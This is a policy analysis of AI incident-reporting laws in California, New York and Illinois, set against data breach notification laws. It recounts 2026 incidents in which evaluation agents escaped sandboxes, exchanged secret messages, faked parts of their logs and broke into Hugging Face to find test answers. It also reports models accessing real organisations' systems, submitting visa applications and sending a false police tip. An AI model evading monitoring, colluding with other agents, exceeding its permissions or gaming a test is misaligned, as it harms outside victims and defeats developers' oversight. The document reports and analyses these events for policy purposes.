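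California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena note. New York has also copied California's list of what a report must contain, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York instead of 15 days.

New York's duty to report may also begin earlier. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the version signed in December required a developer to report an incident if it reasonably believed one had occurred. Hochul's original proposal, like California's law, would have required a report only once an incident had definitely occurred. The difference could matter for the deception category, where a developer may suspect for weeks that a model has misled it before being sure.

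Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules, so it may be able to clarify some of the law's requirements without new legislation. The attorney general enforces the law, and IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that it contains no private right of action. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

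Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to the bill's sponsor in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, developers must report critical safety incidents to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the state's attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. Many breach notification laws also require notice to the attorney general. In California and New York, developers send the initial report to a different office, though the attorneys general enforce the laws.

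The Illinois act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are complying (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither of the other states requires this. An auditor with access to a company's records might find an incident that the company had failed to report, whereas a regulator that only receives reports cannot easily notice a missing one. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The act also prevents Illinois's cities and counties from regulating AI themselves (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

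All three states use the same definition, so a developer covered by all of them will soon have to report a single event three times. California's 15-day limit will give the developer little extra time, because New York and Illinois will require reports within three days.

### Federal opposition

The federal government could still override these laws. A week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal officials to challenge one in court. Congress can override state laws with a federal law, but it had not done so when Illinois acted in July. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had by then created essentially a national framework.

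States have continued to pursue legislation despite the opposition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, much as ChoicePoint used California's breach law as a guide for the notification letters it sent nationwide.

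California's law lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer can choose to follow the federal standard instead, even if it does not require a report to California. A developer that makes this choice and fails to meet the federal standard also violates California's law.

### Comparison with breach notification laws

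The table sets out the rules as they stand in December 2026, including those that have not yet taken effect.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Penalty or other enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical breach notification law | Any organisation holding residents' personal data | An unauthorised person obtains the data, often with a harm threshold | No fixed limit in most states; 30 to 60 days in others | People affected, and usually a state agency | People affected receive a notice; 21 jurisdictions publish notices in a searchable form | Civil penalties; people affected can sue in 24 jurisdictions |
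| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National regulator, or the AI Office for some providers | Provider has no duty to publish the report | Set by member states; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under the AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national regulators where appropriate | Provider has no duty to publish the report | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
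| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Cal OES; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymous annual summary | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Developer has no duty to publish the report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
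| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Developer has no duty to publish the report | Includes annual independent audits of large developers |

The AI laws require faster reports than most breach notification laws, but about fewer events and from far fewer organisations. Their supporters also want the reports for a different purpose. Arnold and Llerena describe the main purpose as closing the gap between what companies and governments know about AI and its risks. Breach notification laws at first informed governments only incidentally.

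Reporting to officials makes sense when an incident has no identifiable victim. If a model deceives its developer during internal work, there may be nobody to notify, and the public could do little about it. A regulator could at least ask whether other developers had seen the same behaviour.

Other incidents do have victims who could protect themselves. Suppose a developer's AI agents break into a hospital's network and copy its patient records. None of the AI laws requires the developer to warn the hospital or its patients, even if the developer must report the incident to the state. The hospital would have to notify its patients under its state's breach notification law, but only once it had discovered the intrusion, so a state agency could know about the breach before the hospital did.

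When reports are confidential, the result also depends heavily on the office that receives them. Some customers who are told about a breach can freeze their credit reports even if officials do nothing, but if a developer tells only Cal OES about an incident, nobody outside government can respond unless officials act on the report or pass it on. Bommasani told CalMatters that the effect of California's law would depend largely on how well the state implemented and enforced it, and on the resources it gave the agencies responsible.

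## The first test of California's law in 2026

The first prominent test of California's duty to report AI incidents came in July, just over six months after the duty took effect, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers without being told to. A state official later said that the law had not required OpenAI to report the break-in. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating another part of the law by releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own safety framework called for. OpenAI denied the accusation (Fortune, 2026).

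### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on several of its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without open access to the internet, to keep them from causing harm.

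Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test had 898 problems, and the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93 percent of those the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Most of the agents already had the correct answer through cheating, but they had read that the test would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

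| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message asking other agents for help |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI's security staff respond |
| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face login details and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
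| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 10 August | A Cal OES official discusses the incident at a legislative hearing |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI therefore had two warnings before the attack. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know that agents had been using the service to send messages, or did not see why it mattered. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, and the hacking tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate.

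In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) gives figures from METR, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. About 1,200 agents found where the messages were kept, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. From 13 July, agents also went further into OpenAI's own research network, which is how the company finally caught them.

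### How the public found out

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack of more than 17,000 recorded actions, in which the intruder reached some internal datasets and several sets of login credentials. The company had told law enforcement, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens. It did not know which model powered the attacking agents or who was running them.

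OpenAI (2026) gave the answer in a voluntary post on 21 July, two days after its own security alert. If California's law had applied, the company would have had until early August to report. The post also contained far more than the "short and plain statement" the law requires. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that the companies' own disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under the law.

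But OpenAI chose what to include, and the July post mentioned neither the warning signs in May nor the messages between agents. Those details emerged over the next five weeks. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that OpenAI staff described the agents' collaboration at a security conference in early August. The report of 26 August then set out the sequence of events from May onwards.

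OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to help trace the intrusion, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study why the agents had behaved as they did. METR and Redwood published their own findings, but they had agreed to strict limits. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sightings in May and the discovery on 19 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them.

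OpenAI also gave METR free access to its models for the investigation, which used about $400,000 worth, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. These ties don't make the findings about the agents wrong, and some of the findings embarrassed OpenAI. But the investigators could not say whether managers should have stopped the tests in May or July, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

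### What Cal OES decided

The hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), is the main public record of the state's position. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of homeland security at Cal OES, told legislators that the public knew about the summer's incidents because companies had volunteered the information, not because the law had made them report it. Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come in through the state's portal. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

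He did not say which threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan responded with a list that apparently included the thresholds for computing power, spending, deaths and damage, and Snow said only that his office was still evaluating them. The difference matters because a company whose models fall below the computing threshold has no duties under the law, while a company above it may just have had an incident of a kind it didn't have to report.

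Cal OES later gave Mission Local a statement that points to the second explanation. A spokesperson said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, because an office concerned with catastrophic risk has little to learn from criminals stealing a developer's payroll records. But the break-in at Hugging Face was a different sort of event, as Snow had told the hearing. The cases he was tracking involved no human attacker, and they harmed businesses that did not know the tests were taking place.

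### The four categories

In July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena checked the break-in against the four kinds of critical safety incident. The break-in did not cause enough harm to fall into any of the first three.

The first category, which concerns a model's weights, requires a death or injury. Nobody reported either, so the category does not apply, regardless of what the agents reached inside OpenAI's network.

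The second category is a catastrophic risk that materialises. The break-in met part of the definition, which lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the kinds of conduct it covers. But the break-in killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

The third category, loss of control, applies only when the loss of control causes death or bodily injury, so whether the event was a loss of control does not affect the duty to report it. The term seems to describe what happened, but OpenAI's representative at the August hearing declined to classify the event while the investigation continued. He said that "loss of control" had technical and legal meanings, which depend partly on whether a model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether people could contain it.

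This requirement makes the duty to report depend heavily on luck. Suppose the agents had looked for their answers on a hospital's computers, and the disruption had delayed treatment and injured one patient. OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident, even though its mistakes and the agents' behaviour would have been the same. California's breach notification law avoids this problem because it has no harm threshold.

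That leaves deception, which requires no harm but has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena were unsure about all of them.

The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had only used every available means of solving the problem. Later evidence makes deception more likely. According to Mission Local's summary of METR's report, agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. METR published the report 16 days after Snow told legislators that the threshold had not been met.

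The second condition is that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the words of the law better. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on set problems in a controlled environment, not to see whether agents would deceive the company or attack a real business. The exclusion also applies only to the deception category, so it would not exempt a model that injured someone during a safety test from the other three categories.

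The last condition, that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase this risk to some extent. They consider a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries far from a catastrophe.

The break-in may still have been reportable, though a company could argue otherwise in good faith. The law's test is whether an event demonstrated a greater risk, and a harmless event can do that. Hundreds of agents had evaded OpenAI's controls and attacked another company without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI itself called this a "warning shot" and evidence that such agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". If a developer draws that conclusion from an event, it is hard to see why a regulator should not hear about it.

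Arnold and Llerena object that this approach is backwards, because a developer must establish that a model was deceptive and that the risk has increased before it has to report, while officials need reports to find out such things. In this case, OpenAI and three outside organisations took more than a month to produce a full account, and the deadline for a report would have passed weeks earlier.

The narrow trigger resulted partly from a political compromise. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, had written a stricter bill that the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. In July Wiener told KQED that he still thought the current law was strong. In September he told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the break-in.

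### Other incidents that year

The break-in was one of several incidents that developers or journalists revealed in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that none of that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had triggered the law.

A day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted material on GitHub, a code-sharing site. No harm was reported, so only the law's deception category could have applied.

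After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. A company representative told the August hearing that the models had not broken out of anything. An outside firm that ran the tests had left the internet connected by mistake, although according to the instructions there was no connection. The organisations had names very similar to the fictional targets', and the models attacked them with basic techniques.

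These cases are further from the legal definition than OpenAI's. Nobody was hurt, and by Anthropic's account the models believed they were still inside the exercise, so they were not trying to deceive the company. However, the representative also said that Claude, Anthropic's model, had realised it had internet access, which makes it less clear what Claude believed. She said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If she meant that its training fell below the law's computing threshold, an incident involving only that model would not be reportable even if it had injured someone.

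Meta's agents also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, according to Snow, but he gave no details that would allow a similar analysis.

OpenAI's agents took over the dormant German wiki in May, and the public learned of it in early September, when Reuters connected the company to the takeover. Mission Local reports that California's law did not cover this incident either, so OpenAI did not have to give California the formal reports that European officials received on both events.

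### Whether a duty to report would have mattered

These cases expose a gap in the conditions that trigger California's reporting duty. They cannot show whether mandatory reporting changes how developers behave, because the duty apparently never applied. There is also no comparison group, because nearly all of the few companies that train frontier models are subject to the same rules.

When OpenAI promptly disclosed the attack in July, Hugging Face had already announced it and called in law enforcement, so OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent. Its disclosure is therefore weak evidence that a legal duty is unnecessary. In the German wiki case, no company had raised the alarm, and the public didn't hear for months. Two incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but they are what one would expect if developers disclose mainly when someone else is likely to.

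A lower reporting threshold might have helped most in May. If developers had been required to report any case of agents evading their controls, OpenAI would have had to report the late May sightings to Cal OES by mid-June, almost a month before the attack. Officials could then have asked whether the tests were safe to continue. This assumes that the team that saw the activity would have recognised it as reportable and told the right people. OpenAI's account gives reason to doubt that, since the same information did not reach the leaders who dealt with the outage in July. But a legal deadline might have given the company a reason to set up a better system for passing on such information.

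One clear benefit of the public disclosure was that it led Anthropic to search its records. Security officers interviewed by the Samuelson Clinic had described the same effect from disclosures of data breaches. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have prompted the search unless officials had passed on a warning.

Nobody outside the state government can tell how many reports the law has produced. Snow did not give a number when Bauer-Kahan asked, and she told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Snow said that Cal OES had briefed developers on their obligations after the summer's incidents and was still writing procedures for handling reports, seven months after the law took effect. Even a published count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no serious incidents had happened, that the incidents fell outside the definition, or that companies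 had failed to report them. KQED noted in July that silence from other developers is not evidence that their models have never escaped.

The Assembly returned to the law on 27 October with a hearing to review its results (listed in California Assembly, *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*). By then, OpenAI had asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and Newsom had ordered officials to recommend changes, including wider incident reporting (Moses 2026, in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

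### The investigation and the lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the break-in during the summer. He could seek a penalty under the frontier AI law for failing to report only if the incident was reportable, and Cal OES's position would make that hard to prove. Even the maximum penalty would be trivial for OpenAI.

On 16 November the state sued OpenAI ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", *Los Angeles Times*). The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That allegation does not depend on whether the company should have filed a report with Cal OES.

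That argument will probably depend heavily on what OpenAI knew in May. An attack is easier to foresee if staff have already watched agents evade their restrictions, though OpenAI can reply that the people in charge had not understood what those staff had seen. In a lawsuit, the state can test this by demanding internal documents and questioning witnesses under oath, which the reporting law does not let it do. METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine the company's handling of the incident, and members of Congress who asked OpenAI for key records had received little.

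## What the breach evidence implies for AI reporting

Supporters of breach notification laws expected them to prompt victims to protect themselves, push companies to improve their security, and help other organisations learn from what had gone wrong. AI reporting laws rarely warn victims, and confidentiality weakens the pressure on companies to prevent incidents. Their benefits therefore depend mainly on organisations learning from incidents, an effect that studies of breach laws hardly measured.

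### Warning those affected

A breach letter lets its recipient take a particular precaution, but for most of the incidents that AI laws cover, there is no specific person to warn.

The exception is an organisation whose systems an AI agent has entered or misused. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two such cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police could have discounted the tip once they knew its source, so telling them promptly would have helped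 more than a report to any regulator.

A duty to warn such organisations would avoid the main objections to breach letters. The developer would send one message instead of thousands of letters, and the recipient would usually have staff who could act on it. None of the three state laws includes this duty, but the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA now recommend something close to it. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents, including coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

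A developer can warn a victim only if it knows its own agent was responsible. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, therefore recommends more reliable ways of tracing agents.

### Deterring developers

A data breach can cost a company money through notification letters, lawsuits and perhaps lost customers. A confidential report to Cal OES does not lead directly to any of these. Customers and investors do not hear about the incident, and a victim who does not know who caused the harm cannot sue. Kesari's estimate for attorney general notice suggests that a report to an official can deter without publicity. But that evidence is fairly weak, and an attorney general can investigate and sue, while Cal OES mainly receives and reviews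 reports.

Confidentiality does make it easier to persuade developers to report. A developer that cares only about money will report an incident if

q × F > C

where q is the chance that officials would otherwise find out, F is what the developer would then lose, and C is the cost of reporting. Suppose that the developer would lose only California's maximum fine of $1 million and that the chance of discovery is 50 percent. It will report if doing so costs less than $500,000. A short confidential form costs far less than that, but a public report that led to lawsuits could cost far more. A small fine may therefore be enough to get confidential reports filed, though the low cost of filing one also gives the developer little reason to prevent the incident. If California published the reports, it would need larger fines or better ways of finding incidents that developers had concealed.

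Frontier developers may still respond more strongly to incident reporting than the average company did to breach laws. Local businesses hardly changed how they maintained their web servers, but Kim and colleagues found larger reductions in breaches among firms that relied heavily on sensitive data. Only a few companies train frontier models, and journalists, researchers and competitors watch them closely. An attack by an AI company's own agents is still major news, unlike a typical one of the thousands of data breaches each year.

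OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face break-in became public fits this view. The Next Web reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. But OpenAI had good reasons to pause once it discovered the attack, so the pause is weak evidence for the effect of publicity.

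Publicity about an incident can also make an AI company look good. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, quoted by The Next Web, pointed out that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. A retailer that loses card numbers gets no such benefit. Publishing what the company did wrong, such as missing earlier warnings, should therefore deter more than publishing only what the model did.

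### Learning from incidents

Comparisons between states miss most of what organisations learn from one another's breaches, and the main evidence that this learning happens comes from the Samuelson Clinic's seven interviews. Breach research therefore gives little indication of how much an AI reporting law could achieve by helping organisations learn from one another's incidents.

Incident reporting may achieve more in AI than breach notification did for data security. Companies already understood the risk of a lost laptop when states passed their breach laws, but AI agents are failing in ways that surprise their developers. Developers build similar agents and test them in similar environments, so a weakness in one company's agents probably exists in others'. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers quickly found similar incidents of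 their own after OpenAI's disclosure.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for reports that include preventing repeats, revealing new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. All of these require more detail than the "short and plain statement" that California asks for, and they require someone to pass the lessons on. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, also stresses getting timely and usable information to the right people. GovAI observes that even the EU does not require outside investigations of incidents or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

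According to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Lee Dixon and Frase, 2024), American transport regulators have a more complete system. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents and publishes a list of the safety improvements it most wants. It cannot force anyone to adopt them, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can set and enforce rules for vehicles. A state office that only collects AI incident reports does not investigate causes or set and enforce rules.

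If learning is the main purpose of an AI reporting law, a harm threshold makes little sense. Confidential reports don't worry the public, and a harmless incident can reveal the same fault as a harmful one. The new federal guidance accordingly covers near misses, which Hoefer describes as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

### What the reform proposals would change

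Lee Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommend requiring companies to report some incidents, letting them volunteer others, and letting members of the public report incidents too. They found that relying on voluntary reports in health care had left some incidents unreported, while mandatory systems miss anything outside the legal definition of an incident.

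The breach evidence supports this mix. Companies kept many breaches secret until laws required disclosure, and in 2026 a victim, Hugging Face, was the first to reveal OpenAI's attack. Matias and Zhang give another reason not to rely on frontier developers alone. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between machines. The developer of such a model may never learn how someone has used it.

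California already has a version of all three, since developers have volunteered information and the public can report incidents on Cal OES's website. Requiring Cal OES to review the public's reports and check them against developers' own would be an easy improvement.

The CSET paper also recommends one national set of minimum requirements. It warns that states adopted a standard list of serious medical incidents in different ways, which made their data hard to combine. Breach lists have the same problem. California, New York and Illinois currently share a definition of a critical safety incident, but their definitions will diverge if California widens its own and the others do not follow. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a federal bill, introduced in June, that would require reports on models' dangerous capabilities.

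Arnold and Llerena would redefine reportable incidents as those most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. These include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report the theft of a model even if it hurt nobody. OpenAI's August 2026 request is much narrower. The company wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

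The federal guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. The table shows how these definitions would probably apply to three events from 2026 and one hypothetical theft.

| Event | California's current law | OpenAI's definition | Federal control incident | Arnold and Llerena's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
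| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet, late May | Probably not | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's model submits visa applications | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No | No, because the model is the target | Yes |

OpenAI's definition covers the attack that had just embarrassed the company but might miss the warning signs that came before it. It would also exclude agents that misuse a public website without breaking into anything. A reporting law based on this definition would be better than the current law but would reveal few new kinds of failure.

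Arnold and Llerena's trigger would reveal more but be harder to enforce. Whether an event was "unexpected" depends on what the developer expected, and the developer has an incentive to say it was not surprised. Harm thresholds in breach laws have a similar weakness. A short list of observable events would leave less room for argument. It could include an agent gaining unauthorised access to an outside system, an agent disabling or evading monitoring, and the theft of a model's weights.

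No list will stay complete for long, so Arnold and Llerena want to let an agency update it by making rules, though that can be slow. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but left an agency to write the details. Four years later, a reportable incident still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would be safer for legislators to put the list in the law and let the agency add to it, so that reporting could begin at once.

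Arnold and Llerena also want officials to have investigative powers, and the events of 2026 strongly support that proposal. Unlike the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, an official with the power to demand records could have asked how OpenAI detected the attack, how long that took and whether staff had seen similar behaviour before.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It takes its title from an approach set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which lets companies design their own safety practices while officials check their claims. It says that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and that early decisions, such as how to sort this information, will shape the state's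 oversight for years. California's experience with breaches supports this, since the state started collecting notices late and has no official record of the first eight years of its breach notification law.

The state has begun to act on these criticisms. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, the State of California asked for advice on making a range of loss-of-control incidents reportable, including those that large developers had recently disclosed. Covering those incidents is a sensible minimum, but a definition based on them could miss new kinds of failure. The recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), call for wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra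 has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The case against wider reporting

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for relying on disclosure and incident reports instead of technical requirements or approval before release. This leaves companies free to experiment and lets legislators write later rules in response to demonstrated risks. That is a reasonable argument against detailed technical rules, but it doesn't justify a narrow reporting trigger. Legislators can respond to risks only if they hear about them, and the first year of SB 53 has shown that serious incidents can fall outside its definition of what must be reported.

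A wider trigger could also overwhelm officials with trivial reports. This has happened with data breaches. In 2018, companies reported 57 a day to the Dutch regulator. AI models misbehave often enough to cause the same problem. Arnold and Llerena quote a METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests.

The number of reports would depend heavily on the definition of a reportable incident. A duty to report unauthorised access to real organisations would have produced only three reports from the 141,000 test records that Anthropic searched. But if developers had to report every attempt to cheat, and 1 percent of the records contained one, the same search would produce 1,410. A better rule would have developers count common events in a regular summary and file individual reports only for rare or serious ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reporting for similar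 reasons, and expect some events to need less reporting once people understand them.

Writing reports also takes up engineers' time while they are trying to stop an incident. A law can reduce this burden by asking for a brief notice at once and a full account later, as the EU's does.

A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a developer that searches its records carefully will have more to report than one that does not. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about risk assessments and propose minimum requirements, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by assessing less. For incidents, this would mean requiring developers to monitor their agents and search their records regularly.

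The best argument for confidentiality is that it makes reports more candid. Hoefer points out that a useful report describes what failed, what engineers knew and when, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. GovAI recommends piloting a "safe harbour", a legal protection for companies that report early and honestly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system.

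Breach research offers mixed evidence on whether confidentiality and protection from lawsuits would make companies report more openly. The Netherlands receives many confidential reports, but they are not necessarily candid, and in the United States the threat of lawsuits did not clearly stop companies from reporting. However, a breach letter includes little about what the company did wrong, so lawyers would probably worry much more about a full account of an AI developer's mistakes.

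A safe harbour could go wrong in the same way as the exemption for encrypted data, by leading developers to do only the minimum needed for legal protection. If filing alone were enough, it would encourage vague reports. Protection should therefore depend on a full explanation of the cause. It should stop plaintiffs from using the report itself, but it should not cover the underlying logs or the company's conduct.

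Officials could also keep the technical details private and, after a delay, publish the developer's name, the date and the general type of incident. Developers might report less candidly, but others would know to search their own records, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure.

### Why the effects will be hard to measure

Researchers could study breach laws because states passed them in different years and the laws covered thousands of organisations. AI reporting laws offer neither advantage. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect a year after California's, but they apply to largely the same few companies. A developer that improves its controls because of California's law improves them for everyone, which is the most extreme form of the residence problem. Companies below the computing threshold are a poor comparison because their less capable models may not be able to cause the same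 incidents.

There is also no reliable record of how many incidents happened before the laws. The main public databases depend on people submitting news stories, so they partly measure what journalists choose to cover. According to Lee Dixon and Frase, the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports of 547 incidents in September 2023, about five per incident. Official figures could also contain duplicates once three states require reports of the same events.

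A new reporting duty will change the number of recorded incidents. Lee Dixon and Frase give the example of American regulators ordering companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance systems. The regulators had investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021. They then recorded 522 crashes involving various levels of automation between July 2021 and May 2023. Much of the increase was probably due to the new reporting requirement, although more such cars were on the road and the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

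Even perfect reporting would leave the problem of small numbers. Suppose that developers report 40 incidents in the year before California changes its law and 40 in the year after. If incidents happen independently, the standard error of the change, on a logarithmic scale, is

√(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.22

The 95 percent confidence interval is therefore −0.44 to +0.44, which in percentages runs from

e^(−0.44) − 1 ≈ −35% to e^(0.44) − 1 ≈ +55%

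The count might still be 40 in both years even if the law had prevented a third of incidents, or if incidents had become 50% more common.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in reports, researchers would need about 350 reports from before the change and 280 from after it. If there were 40 reports a year before the change, collecting enough would take nearly nine years before it and nearly nine years after. AI systems would have changed so much by then that the comparison would mean little.

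The true uncertainty is probably larger, because AI incidents are not independent. One flaw can affect many tests or several developers. If each year's 40 reports came from ten flaws, with four reports per flaw, the interval would run from a fall of 58 percent to a rise of 140 percent.

Growth in the use of AI could also mislead researchers. If agents did three times as much work in the second year and the number of incidents stayed the same, the rate per task would have fallen by two thirds. Researchers will therefore need to know how many incidents developers report and how much they use their agents, for example in hours of operation.

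### What to record from the start

Officials can make later research easier by collecting more than the number of reports. The most useful information is probably the dates when an incident began, when the developer noticed it, and when the developer told the victim and the government. In the Philadelphia case, noticing the false tip took about two months, while telling the police took days or weeks. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a stricter deadline would shorten the second.

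Average detection times can mislead. A developer that starts searching old records will find incidents that are months old, so its average will rise even though it has become more careful. Developers should therefore also report whether they found each incident through live monitoring, a later search or an outside complaint.

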